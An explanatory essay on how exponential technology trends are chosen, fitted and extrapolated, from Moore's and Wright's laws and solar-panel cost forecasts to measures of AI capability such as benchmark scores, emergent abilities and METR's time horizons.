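Doubling the amount of an input doubles its value if each extra unit can be put to a use as valuable as the last. A laboratory with thousands of equally interesting samples to sequence gets twice the results from its budget when the cost of sequencing a sample halves. Halving the cost again no longer doubles the results once the laboratory runs out of samples, or once another cost, such as analysing the data, takes up most of the budget.

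If the amount of work is fixed, the gains shrink, as they did for the postal service whose address-reading machine eliminated fewer corrections with each improvement. A company that pays $1,000 a month to process its payroll can never save more than that, however fast computing improves.

Between these cases, value rises in equal steps as the technical measure grows exponentially. This can happen because each improvement takes a fixed multiple of the resources needed for the previous one, as in searching for chess moves, or because people put a cheaper product to less and less valuable uses, as with light. Such steps may still be worth a lot of money. Thompson and colleagues put the average cost of an offshore well at $650 million, so raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth about $6.5 million a well. An oil company could sensibly pay for ten times the computing power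 to gain a few percentage points.

Many fields rely on computing getting cheaper to keep improving. When price-performance doubles every two years, the same budget buys ten times the computing power in less than seven years. If the doubling time lengthens to five years, that takes almost 17 years. Thompson and colleagues therefore expect progress in these fields to slow as Moore's law breaks down.

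A small improvement is most valuable when it makes something possible for the first time. A computer that takes 30 hours to forecast tomorrow's weather finishes too late, but one twice as fast finishes with nine hours to spare. Oil exploration crossed a similar threshold. In the late 1970s, computers were too slow to model underground rock fully in three dimensions, so companies pieced together flat slices. Three-dimensional modelling had become practical by 1982, and Thompson and colleagues cite success rates of 70 percent for wells drilled with it and 30 to 35 percent without it. Some of the difference may come from companies using the better method at more promising sites.

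The economist Shane Greenstein tried to measure how much such thresholds were worth to people who bought computers between 1968 and 1981. As Bresnahan and Gordon explain, he separated the benefit of cheaper computing from the benefit of machines that could do larger tasks than any earlier machine. These benefits differ because two small computers often can't do the job of one large one, even if their combined capacity is the same. He found that the larger machines provided as much as half of computer users' consumer surplus in the 1970s. A price-performance index omits this benefit, as does Claasen's law, which gives every doubling the same value.

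Crossing a threshold can also reduce the demand for further progress. Deep Blue's designers expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points, and used that figure to plan a machine that could beat Kasparov. Deep Blue beat him in 1997. The cost of the computers behind leading chess programs peaked around then and has fallen since, although the programs have continued to improve.

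## How were the known exponential trends chosen, and how well do they predict?

In August 2011 orthonormal, a user of the forum LessWrong, posted two charts under the title *Why are certain trends so precisely exponential?* One showed that American economic output had grown by about 3.5 percent a year since the Civil War, apart from a dip in the Great Depression that the country later made up. The other showed Moore's law. Orthonormal wondered why both lines were so straight, since wars, taxes and the rise and fall of industries should have made growth faster in some eras than in others.

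One commenter warned against looking only for positive examples, because plenty of trends are not precisely exponential. Another, Pavitra, thought near misses mattered more, because a few nearly perfect lines would be unsurprising if many trends were almost exponential but would need explaining if near misses were rare. A third, Carl Shulman, gave two examples of trends that had recently changed abruptly. Single-processor speed had stopped rising as fast, and progress in genomics had accelerated sharply.

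Selection can produce an impressive record without any dishonesty. Suppose that people track 20 unrelated measures, all growing exponentially, and that each has an even chance of stalling in any decade. The chance that a particular measure lasts 50 years is 1 in 32, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 47 percent. A chart of a surviving measure would show 50 years of steady growth, but that measure would still have only an even chance of lasting another decade.

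Some of the best-known exponential trends were found by looking for them. Moore plotted the neatest of several series, and Kelly collected only measures that grew exponentially. To answer the objection that such trends were cherry-picked, researchers have to choose a set of technologies before looking at how they progressed.

### Taking whatever data exist

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten consecutive years of data on both unit cost and production, provided the unit served the same function throughout. This gave them 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each.

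Using whatever data is available still favors successful products, because a product that failed leaves no ten-year record of prices and sales. Nagy and colleagues mention that annual production rarely fell much in their data, as we would expect if failed products were missing.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with 66 cost series, mostly from the same database. Costs fell by a statistically significant amount in 53 of them, or four fifths, so falling costs are common among technologies that people keep records of. The other 13 included crude oil, gasoline, corn and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

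But this sample of technologies is odd, because 39 of the 53 improving series are for chemicals and metals, and many of those come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Only five series improved at a rate k above 0.12 a year: laser diodes, DRAM, transistors, hard disks and DNA sequencing. The collection is therefore only a partial answer to the objection. Roughly exponential improvement is widespread, but improvement nearly as fast as that of chips is rare, even among the technologies with good records.

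### Time or production?

Nagy and colleagues used their data to compare several proposed laws of progress. The generalised form of Moore's law makes cost depend only on time:

cost = A × e^(−mt)

Wright's law makes it depend on x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever produced:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that the cost of aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The usual interpretation is that manufacturers learn by making things. McNerney and colleagues give 20 percent as a typical reduction, which means the 200th item costs 80 percent as much as the 100th.

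If Wright's law is right, governments can bring down the price of solar panels sooner by paying people to install more of them, but under Moore's law, anyone who wants cheaper panels can only wait.

Nagy and colleagues tested the laws by hindcasting. They picked a past year, fitted each law to the data up to then, forecast the later years and compared the forecasts with what happened. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole series, since a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly. For example, a law by Nordhaus that combines time with total production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the team dropped it from the comparison.

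Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based on economies of scale, which predicts costs from annual production, did worse over short periods. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to predict.

McNerney and colleagues' model of connected components suggests a reason for such differences. A product's total cost falls smoothly when it is spread across many components, because their improvements average out. If one hard-to-improve component accounts for most of the cost, the total barely moves for long periods and then drops suddenly.

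The near-tie between Wright's law and Moore's has a simple mathematical explanation, which Devendra Sahal had pointed out in 1979. If total production grows exponentially at rate g while cost falls exponentially at rate m, then

cost ∝ x^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. For example, if the production of solar panels doubles every three years and their cost falls at m = 0.10, each doubling of production comes with a 26 percent fall in cost. Someone who knows only these figures can't tell whether time or production caused the fall. If production started to double every 18 months instead, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall twice as fast, and Moore's law would predict no change.

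Production grew roughly exponentially in almost all 62 series, so the data contain few cases that could separate the two laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later test, again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's was usually too high by a similar amount, so checking one against the other does little to catch errors. The success of Wright's forecasts also doesn't show that subsidies make a technology cheaper, because Moore's law, which ignores production, would have made nearly the same forecasts.

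### How wrong should a forecaster expect to be?

A straight line through past data gives a single number for each future year, but a planner also needs to know how far off it could be. Farmer and Lafond worked this out by treating the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and the shock is a random number with standard deviation K.

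In the random walk model, price shocks have lasting effects. If a shortage pushes the price of solar panels 20 percent above its trend line, the usual regression forecasts a quick return to the line. The random walk model forecasts a fall at the old rate from the new price, so its forecast stays 20 percent above the old line. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest price gave better forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

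Pavitra had made a related point about American economic output. If each year's growth built on the current level, a shock like the Great Depression should have permanently shifted the trend line, but output returned to its old path. Technologies and economies may therefore need different models, even when both plot as straight lines on a logarithmic axis.

A random-walk forecast goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks keep accumulating, and the forecaster has only estimated μ from past data. If the forecaster has m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error in y is

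K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks and would remain even with unlimited data. The second term comes from error in the slope, which matters more the further the line extends, and this term shrinks as m grows.

For solar panels, K was 0.15. The table gives the typical error (one standard deviation) as a multiple, so 2.0 means a cost twice or half the forecast.

| Years ahead | With 5 past yearly changes | With 16 | With 33 |
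|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Extra data hardly improve a forecast for next year, but they roughly halve the error in a forecast for 20 years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 hindcasts, each of which used only five past changes and covered up to 20 years. As the formula predicts, the errors grew with the horizon and shrank when the hindcasts used more past changes, up to 16. But the errors were larger than the simple formula allows, because a bad year for costs tends to carry over partly into the next. Allowing for this nearly doubles the expected squared error. In the table, the figure for ten years ahead with 33 past changes would rise from 1.7 to 2.1.

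This test somewhat overstates how well the method would forecast in practice. Farmer and Lafond set the strength of the carry-over at 0.63 to match the errors they had observed, while the average estimate from the individual series was only about 0.25. They also used each technology's full history to exclude the 13 that showed no significant improvement. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known that nuclear power would be one of them. According to figures that Farmer and Lafond cite, expert forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

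### A forecast for solar panels

Farmer and Lafond then forecast the price of solar panels, which stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980. Continuing at that rate until 2030 gives

$0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15

With carry-over included, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a standard deviation of 1.03 for y, so the 95 percent range for 2030 runs from about 2 cents to $1.20, a 60-fold spread. They estimate about a 5 percent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

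Such a wide range can still be useful. If a rival technology started at a third of the price of solar panels and never got cheaper, solar would have an even chance of undercutting it by 2024. An investor deciding between the two needs those odds more than the exact price.

The costs of faster-improving technologies also fluctuated more, but forecasts of them can be more useful. Transistor costs fell at a rate of 0.50 a year with K = 0.24, so the simple formula predicts a fall to 1/148 of the starting cost in ten years, with a typical error of a factor of 2.4. Even if the outcome is worse by that factor, the cost falls to 1/63. For solar panels, the ten-year forecast is 37 percent of the starting price, and a typical bad outcome is 63 percent. The transistor forecast is less accurate, but it leaves almost no doubt that transistors will become far cheaper.

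Forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated how fast costs fall. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts for more than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast. But the 2024 review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a 2021 comparison for six energy technologies in which expert forecasts and forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws all tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. The review also reports that Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell inside their predicted range, though four years is a short test compared with the 44 years of data used in the fit.

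### Growth that speeds up

The series in these tests rarely cover more than 40 years. In 2011, Nagy and colleagues examined six of Koh and Magee's long series on information technology, five of which begin in the nineteenth century. They could reject a constant doubling time for all six, and in each the doubling time had become shorter.

One curve that fits this pattern is a hyperbola, on which the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year. Suppose the doubling time was 5 years in 1900 and 2 years in 2000, a decrease of 0.03 years annually. If it then stays at 2 years, performance grows a millionfold between 2000 and 2040. If it keeps shrinking, performance grows about 1.5 billion-fold over the same period and becomes infinite in 2067. Infinite performance is impossible, so a technology on this curve must eventually leave it.

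Nagy and colleagues compared the hyperbola with two exponentials joined at a break and with Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially but performance never becomes infinite. All three curves stay close together through the historical data and diverge enormously afterwards. The two joined exponentials did best for five of the six series on a score that penalises extra parameters, but the differences were too small to decide between the curves.

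A forecaster using joined exponentials must also consider that a trend that has changed once may change again. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments." They let a statistical procedure choose the break for this reason, and they don't interpret the break as the date of a technological revolution.

### The road to orbit

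The best-known success of extrapolation is the US Air Force's 1953 study of speed, which the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine described in a 1961 essay, *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*. According to Stine, Air Force researchers drew the speed curve to convince people that space flight was becoming a reality and that the Air Force should act. They predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital speed in late 1957, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October.

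Extending the trend in the aircraft speed record would have predicted orbital speed in about 1983 or 2003, not on that date. Orbital speed is about 28,000 kilometres per hour, 23 times the 1953 record, and the record's doubling time is 6.7 or 11 years, depending on the starting point.

The curve in Stine's account differed in two ways. It covered every means of transport, from walking and horses to trains, aircraft and rockets, so rockets could take over as aircraft levelled off. It also bent upwards even on a logarithmic axis. Stine recalled that science fiction writers who used a straight exponential had expected space flight around 1975 and a Moon landing around the turn of the century.

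Stine then extended the same curve himself and concluded that people would travel at nearly infinite speed by 1982. He used other curves to predict that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun generates, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. Progress in speed levelled off instead, as Hal Finney pointed out in a mailing-list message that Gregory Sullivan quoted in 1997.

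The curve therefore predicted 1957 correctly but was absurdly wrong about 1982, and nothing in its shape up to 1953 could have shown where it would fail. Its success is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Stine told the story after Sputnik had flown, and people are more likely to retell forecasts that came true.

### Wafers and other absurdities

Moore's projection of a 57-inch silicon wafer by 2000 is the standard example of a ridiculous extrapolation. In a 2003 talk, *No Exponential is Forever*, Moore called it "a bit tongue in cheek" and said that no physical quantity can keep changing exponentially forever.

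Wafers kept growing, but more slowly than he had projected. The first wafers for Fairchild's planar transistors were three quarters of an inch across in 1959, so reaching 57 inches by 2000 would have required a doubling every 6.6 years. They reached about 12 inches, a doubling roughly every ten years. The projection was nearly five times too high after 25 years, which is not much worse than the typical error in 20-year forecasts for solar panels made with little data. It looks ridiculous mainly because a disc nearly five feet wide is easy to picture. If a forecast of components per chip were too high by the same factor, the actual number, doubling every two years, would reach the forecast in less than five years.

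A forecast that sounds absurd can also be right. In 1964, as Moore recalled, three executives made predictions for about ten years ahead. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to produce 750 million logic gates a year. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, and C. Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. These figures implied that the industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000.

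The sum showed that at least one forecast had to be wrong, but not which one. Moore thought Haggerty's figure was perceptive and Knowles's was ridiculous. Knowles was right, Hogan was close after allowing for inflation and larger wafers, and Haggerty's figure was far too low.

Engineers have often erred by expecting progress to stop. In a 1967 passage that appears in *Conservatives*, F. H. Clauser complained that the problems in front of engineers look so formidable that they imagine a natural barrier ahead. Moore admitted that he once thought chip features would never get smaller than one micrometre, and later that a quarter of a micrometre might be the limit. By 2003 manufacturers were producing features of 0.09 micrometres. According to The Technium, scientists at IBM said in 1978 that Moore's law had ten years left, and said the same in 1988.

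### Exponential or S-curve?

Early data give little help in predicting when growth will level off. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion observed that a logistic curve, the simplest S-curve, is extremely similar to an exponential while its values are small. The table compares an exponential that doubles every two years with two S-curves that initially grow at almost the same rate.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
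|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 38 |
| 8 | 160 | 157 | 138 |
| 12 | 640 | 602 | 390 |
| 16 | 2,560 | 2,038 | 719 |
| 20 | 10,240 | 5,059 | 911 |

After eight years, the lower S-curve is only 14 percent below the exponential, about the size of a typical one-year shock to solar prices. An analyst could shrink the gap further by fitting a slightly less steep exponential to the same points. But by year 20, the exponential is 11 times as high as the lower S-curve and twice as high as the upper one.

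Fitting an S-curve instead doesn't solve the problem, because the forecaster then has to estimate a ceiling that has barely affected the data. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer* used S-curves to model the growth in publications on various technologies. Three could not be modelled this way and appeared to still be in the early, exponential phase. The method therefore failed for the youngest fields, where a forecast of the ceiling would have been most useful. The same difficulty underlies disputes over whether AI trends are exponential or S-shaped.

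By the time a ceiling is visible in the data, much of the growth is over. The growth rate of a logistic curve falls to half its original value only when the quantity has reached half its ceiling, which leaves one more doubling at most. The Technium cites American railways, whose total length doubled every decade for 60 years up to 1890. Another century at that rate would have produced hundreds of millions of kilometres of track, but a hundred years later there were fewer than 400,000.

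Forecasters can sometimes use outside knowledge to find a trend's ceiling before it appears in the data, as Moore did when he compared chip sales with the size of the world economy. They can't do this for a quantity with no known limit, such as the number of bits a dollar buys.

### Keeping a law alive

Changing the metric can make a trend seem to continue after the original measure has slowed. Mollick points out that Moore's papers of 1965, 1975 and 1995 each appeared around a transition in the chip industry and gave a slightly different version of the law. In his 2003 talk, Moore attributed the popular figure of 18 months to his Intel colleague David House, who had been estimating how fast processor performance would double.

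In *moores law over 125 years* (2023), Jurvetson defends a larger change of metric, from transistor counts to computing power. He argues that customers buy computing speed and storage, and that nobody outside a chip company needs to care about transistor counts. He therefore prefers Kurzweil's chart, which goes back well before the first chip.

This is a reasonable change, because the chart uses one measure throughout and that measure is closer to what buyers want. It would be different to chart transistor counts until they slowed, then clock speed until it stalled, and then the number of cores. If each of the 20 measures has an even chance of stalling in any decade, and new measures replace those that stall, the chance that all 20 stall in the same decade is about one in a million. A chart-maker who can switch freely will therefore almost always have a rising line.

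A forecast is useful only if it predicts the quantity that a plan depends on. A company that planned in 2000 for faster clock speeds gained little from the continued growth in transistor counts if its program could use only one core.

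## What can be plotted for AI capability?

Some of the inputs to AI progress are as easy to chart as transistors. Developers can count the arithmetic operations used to train a system, the chips that perform them and the money they cost. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time of training computation for leading systems at five to six months between 2010 and 2024, which implies total growth of between 270 million-fold and 13 billion-fold. Counting an operation on 8-bit numbers as equivalent to one on 32-bit numbers introduces an error, but it is small relative to growth of this size.

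Like the computing power behind weather forecasts, these are inputs. A company deciding whether to give a job to an AI system wants to know the system's capability, or what it can do, but capability has no natural unit. Researchers therefore plot stand-ins, such as test scores or the length of the tasks a system completes. Each stand-in raises the question of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what people use it to represent.

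### Why test scores flatten

The most common stand-in is the percentage of questions that a system answers correctly on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the usual relationship between capability and score with an S-curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is larger when the questions are all similar in difficulty. Suppose a is 1 and capability rises by two units every year.

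| Year | C − D | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 38 |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 38 |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 10 |

A benchmark measures progress only within a limited range of difficulty. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, was far more capable than its predecessor, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. A chart of benchmark scores could therefore show progress taking off in year 2 and stalling in year 4, even if capability rose steadily throughout.

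The choice of questions can make the early rise in scores steeper. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, point out that some benchmark designers selected questions that the best systems of the time got wrong, so scores on those benchmarks start low.

### Sudden abilities

By 2022, researchers had noticed that some abilities, which they called emergent, were missing from small language models (AI systems that generate text) but appeared abruptly in larger ones. If these jumps were real, a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill that nobody could have predicted from the trend in smaller ones.

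*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability p^L. For a five-digit sum with one digit per token, that probability is p^5.

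| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily until it nears zero, but the share of perfect answers stays low and then shoots up.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on the scoring method. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing scoring, the ability to solve these problems appeared suddenly in the largest models. When the researchers instead counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. Using more test questions, they also found that the small models got a few problems right. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent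 of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match with a target text.

Later researchers found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved copies of models from different stages of training. Even with continuous scores, such as the probability a model gave to the correct answer, performance improved only after the model's overall prediction error had fallen below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared copies of a model trained from different random starting settings. Their continuous scores still fell into separate clusters. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same time.

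Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think Schaeffer and colleagues had fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness as contested. These replies make it hard to believe that scoring explains every jump. But many jumps disappeared when researchers counted partly correct answers, and the replies don't show that those jumps were real.

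All-or-nothing scoring is also reasonable. An accountant needs the whole sum to be right, so the model does become useful to them suddenly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the debate is also about what a score means for mastery of the task.

### Measuring ability in human time

METR, a research organisation, avoids the 100% ceiling on percentages by expressing AI ability as a length of time. Kwa and colleagues developed the method there, starting with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. A typical one-hour task is writing a program to convert data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is making a financial program run 30 times as fast.

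They then paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and timed each attempt. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human times. Each AI system attempted every task about eight times, and the researchers marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

The last step was to fit a curve for each system, showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the fitted equation is

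log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α measures the system's ability and β is the amount of log-odds it loses each time the task doubles in length. At a success rate of 50 percent, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. Setting the left side to zero gives the length h at which the system succeeds half the time:

log₂(h) = α/β, so h = 2^(α/β)

This length is the system's 50 percent time horizon. For METR's tasks, β is about 0.6 in natural logarithms, so every gain of 0.6 in α doubles the horizon.

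| Ability (α) | α/β | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 5 | 32 minutes |
| 3.6 | 6 | 64 minutes |
| 4.2 | 7 | 128 minutes |
| 4.8 | 8 | 256 minutes |

With each row, ability rises by the same amount and the horizon doubles, so linear gains in ability appear as exponential growth in task length.

The same equation gives horizons for other success rates. The log-odds of 80 percent are ln 4, or 1.39, so the 80 percent horizon is shorter than the 50 percent horizon by 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings, or a factor of about five. Kwa and colleagues found a factor of four to six. By the same equation, a 99 percent horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50 percent one, but Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure horizons at such high success rates with confidence.

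The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent range of 166 to 240 days. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that release dates play no part in fitting the curves, so the method allowed the horizons to level off. Kwa and colleagues also had evidence for using a logarithm in the equation, since average success rates fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time tasks took humans.

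### Whose minutes?

Minutes are a fixed unit with a true zero, but how many minutes a task takes depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some tasks that involved working on METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI systems' performance on these tasks was consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the staff's times would predict.

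Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measurements of how long people take to do the tasks are so flawed that the chart can't be fixed. The people who took the longer tests came mostly from METR employees' professional networks, and there were about three successful attempts per task. They earned an hourly rate, which rewarded slowness, although they could also earn bonuses for speed. METR reviewed recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes and found that people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. About a third of the tasks in the largest set also had public solutions, which AI systems may have seen in training.

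METR's defenders reply that the trend matters more than the level. If every estimate of how long a task takes a human is five times too long, every horizon is also five times too long, and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin answers that the errors probably differ between short and long tasks, which is a stronger objection. For example, if a horizon has grown 1,024-fold (ten doublings) in contractors' time, but experts are 5 times as fast as contractors on the shortest tasks and 18 times as fast on the longest, the horizon has grown only 284-fold in experts' time. A doubling time of 207 days would then become 254 days.

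But the time spent reading instructions inflates the measured length of short tasks most, and correcting for it would make growth look faster. The errors partly offset each other, and even with the hypothetical correction, growth is still exponential, with a doubling time of less than nine months. Witkin's evidence therefore weakens claims about what "humans" can do in five hours more than it weakens the case that the trend exists.

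His doubts about realism are harder to answer. METR's tasks have automatic scoring, few penalties for mistakes and no other people to deal with. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for messiness, meaning how closely they resembled real work in these ways. No system succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half, but performance on those tasks improved at a similar rate to that on the tidier ones.

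### An index with no outside unit

Instead of timing people, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind combined 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Their method, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, resembles item-response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores under the S-curve equation. Two models can be compared even if they weren't scored on the same benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

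The equation uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change its result. Neither does multiplying them all by ten and dividing every slope by ten. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, but their ratio is meaningless because the zero is arbitrary. The published index uses a different scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

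The best models' capabilities rose along a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues then related these estimates to METR's horizons, using the models that had both. The best fit was

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

which explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The equation gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of about three hours. The same progress is therefore 1.05 units on one chart and nearly 50-fold on the other. A reader who sees only the first may conclude that AI is improving steadily, and a reader who sees only the second that it is racing ahead, but they are largely looking at one trend on two axes.

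The index covers more subjects than METR's software tasks, but it combines them into a single number. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their index scores predicted, and worse on one that used images. A buyer who needs only one of these skills would do better to look at the benchmark for that skill.

### When ten times longer is not ten times harder

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results in October 2026, when the data covered 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They wanted to find out whether each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount, as METR's equation assumes.

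They replaced log₂(t) in the equation with a flexible curve f, which could rise quickly in some places and slowly in others but could never fall:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

In the model's main version, human time predicts only the average difficulty of a task. The model estimates each task's own difficulty from the results of all the systems that attempted it, and it allows related tasks to be harder or easier as a group. It also accounts for the fact that a system's repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same outcome. A system's attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, whereas the simpler method, which treats attempts as independent, predicts only about 60 percent.

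The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that half-hour tasks were hardly any harder for AI systems than two-minute ones. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

A made-up example shows how this can distort a trend. Suppose a system gains one step of ability a year. Each doubling of the time a task takes a human normally adds one step of difficulty, but going from 2 to 30 minutes also adds only one. If the horizon starts at 1 minute, it reaches 2 minutes after one year, 30 after two and 60 after three. It grows 15-fold in the second year and only doubles in the first and third, even though ability rises at a constant rate.

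Nguyen and Fithian checked that their curve was not just fitting noise by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group's results from the other four. On average, their method beat a version of METR's on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the flat stretch matters most. For most individual systems, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

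They also plotted the ability estimates α. When they converted these to minutes with the formula 2^(u + vα), choosing u and v to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). Their own corrected horizons matched METR's less well. One flat stretch in the curve hardly changes a system's estimated ability, which depends on its results across all the tasks, but it can change the horizon more, because the horizon depends on where the curve crosses 50 percent.

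Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR's method may be estimating ability in general rather than a time horizon. This supports the trend in one way, because the straight line on METR's chart doesn't depend on the awkward stretch. But it weakens the interpretation that made the chart popular. If the points represent ability scores, the doubling comes from raising 2 to the power of those scores, and "minutes" is a label for the result.

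### Five questions about validity

Nguyen and Fithian list five questions to ask about any measure that converts AI ability into an outside unit. Are the tasks representative of real ones? Can one number for ability and one for difficulty predict the results well? Does the unit mean the same thing for every task, and have researchers measured it accurately? Does the unit predict how hard tasks are for AI? Is the relationship between the unit and that difficulty the same across the whole range?

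Witkin's criticisms mostly concern the first and third questions. Nguyen and Fithian assume good answers to the first three and test the last two. They find that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well across METR's tasks as a whole, but badly among tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes. METR's tasks take up to about 30 hours, and they see no guarantee that the relationship will stay nearly linear for longer tasks. A linear fit would not reveal another flat or steep stretch beyond that range.

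*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by contrast, treats the clear trend line as a sign that METR is measuring something real. It also notes exceptions, including simple spatial puzzles that are quick for people but hard for AI systems. A regular trend is good evidence that the measure isn't noise, but it doesn't show what the measure tracks, and Nguyen and Fithian's results give a reason to think it may be something other than time.

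### Does human time predict AI success outside software?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine other benchmarks, using published scores and both measured and estimated human times. Horizons in science questions, mathematics contests and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, though it warned that benchmark designers may favour fields where progress is likely.

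The slope β shows whether a horizon is meaningful in each field. METR regarded a slope below 0.25 as too weak. Programming contests were well above that threshold, because their harder problems also take people longer. Questions about videos fell below it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67 percent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success would fall below 50 percent only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. Video length is a poor guide to difficulty, probably because a question about a long film can require as few steps as one about a short clip. On a set of science questions, the time people needed stopped predicting success once the best systems answered nearly everything correctly.

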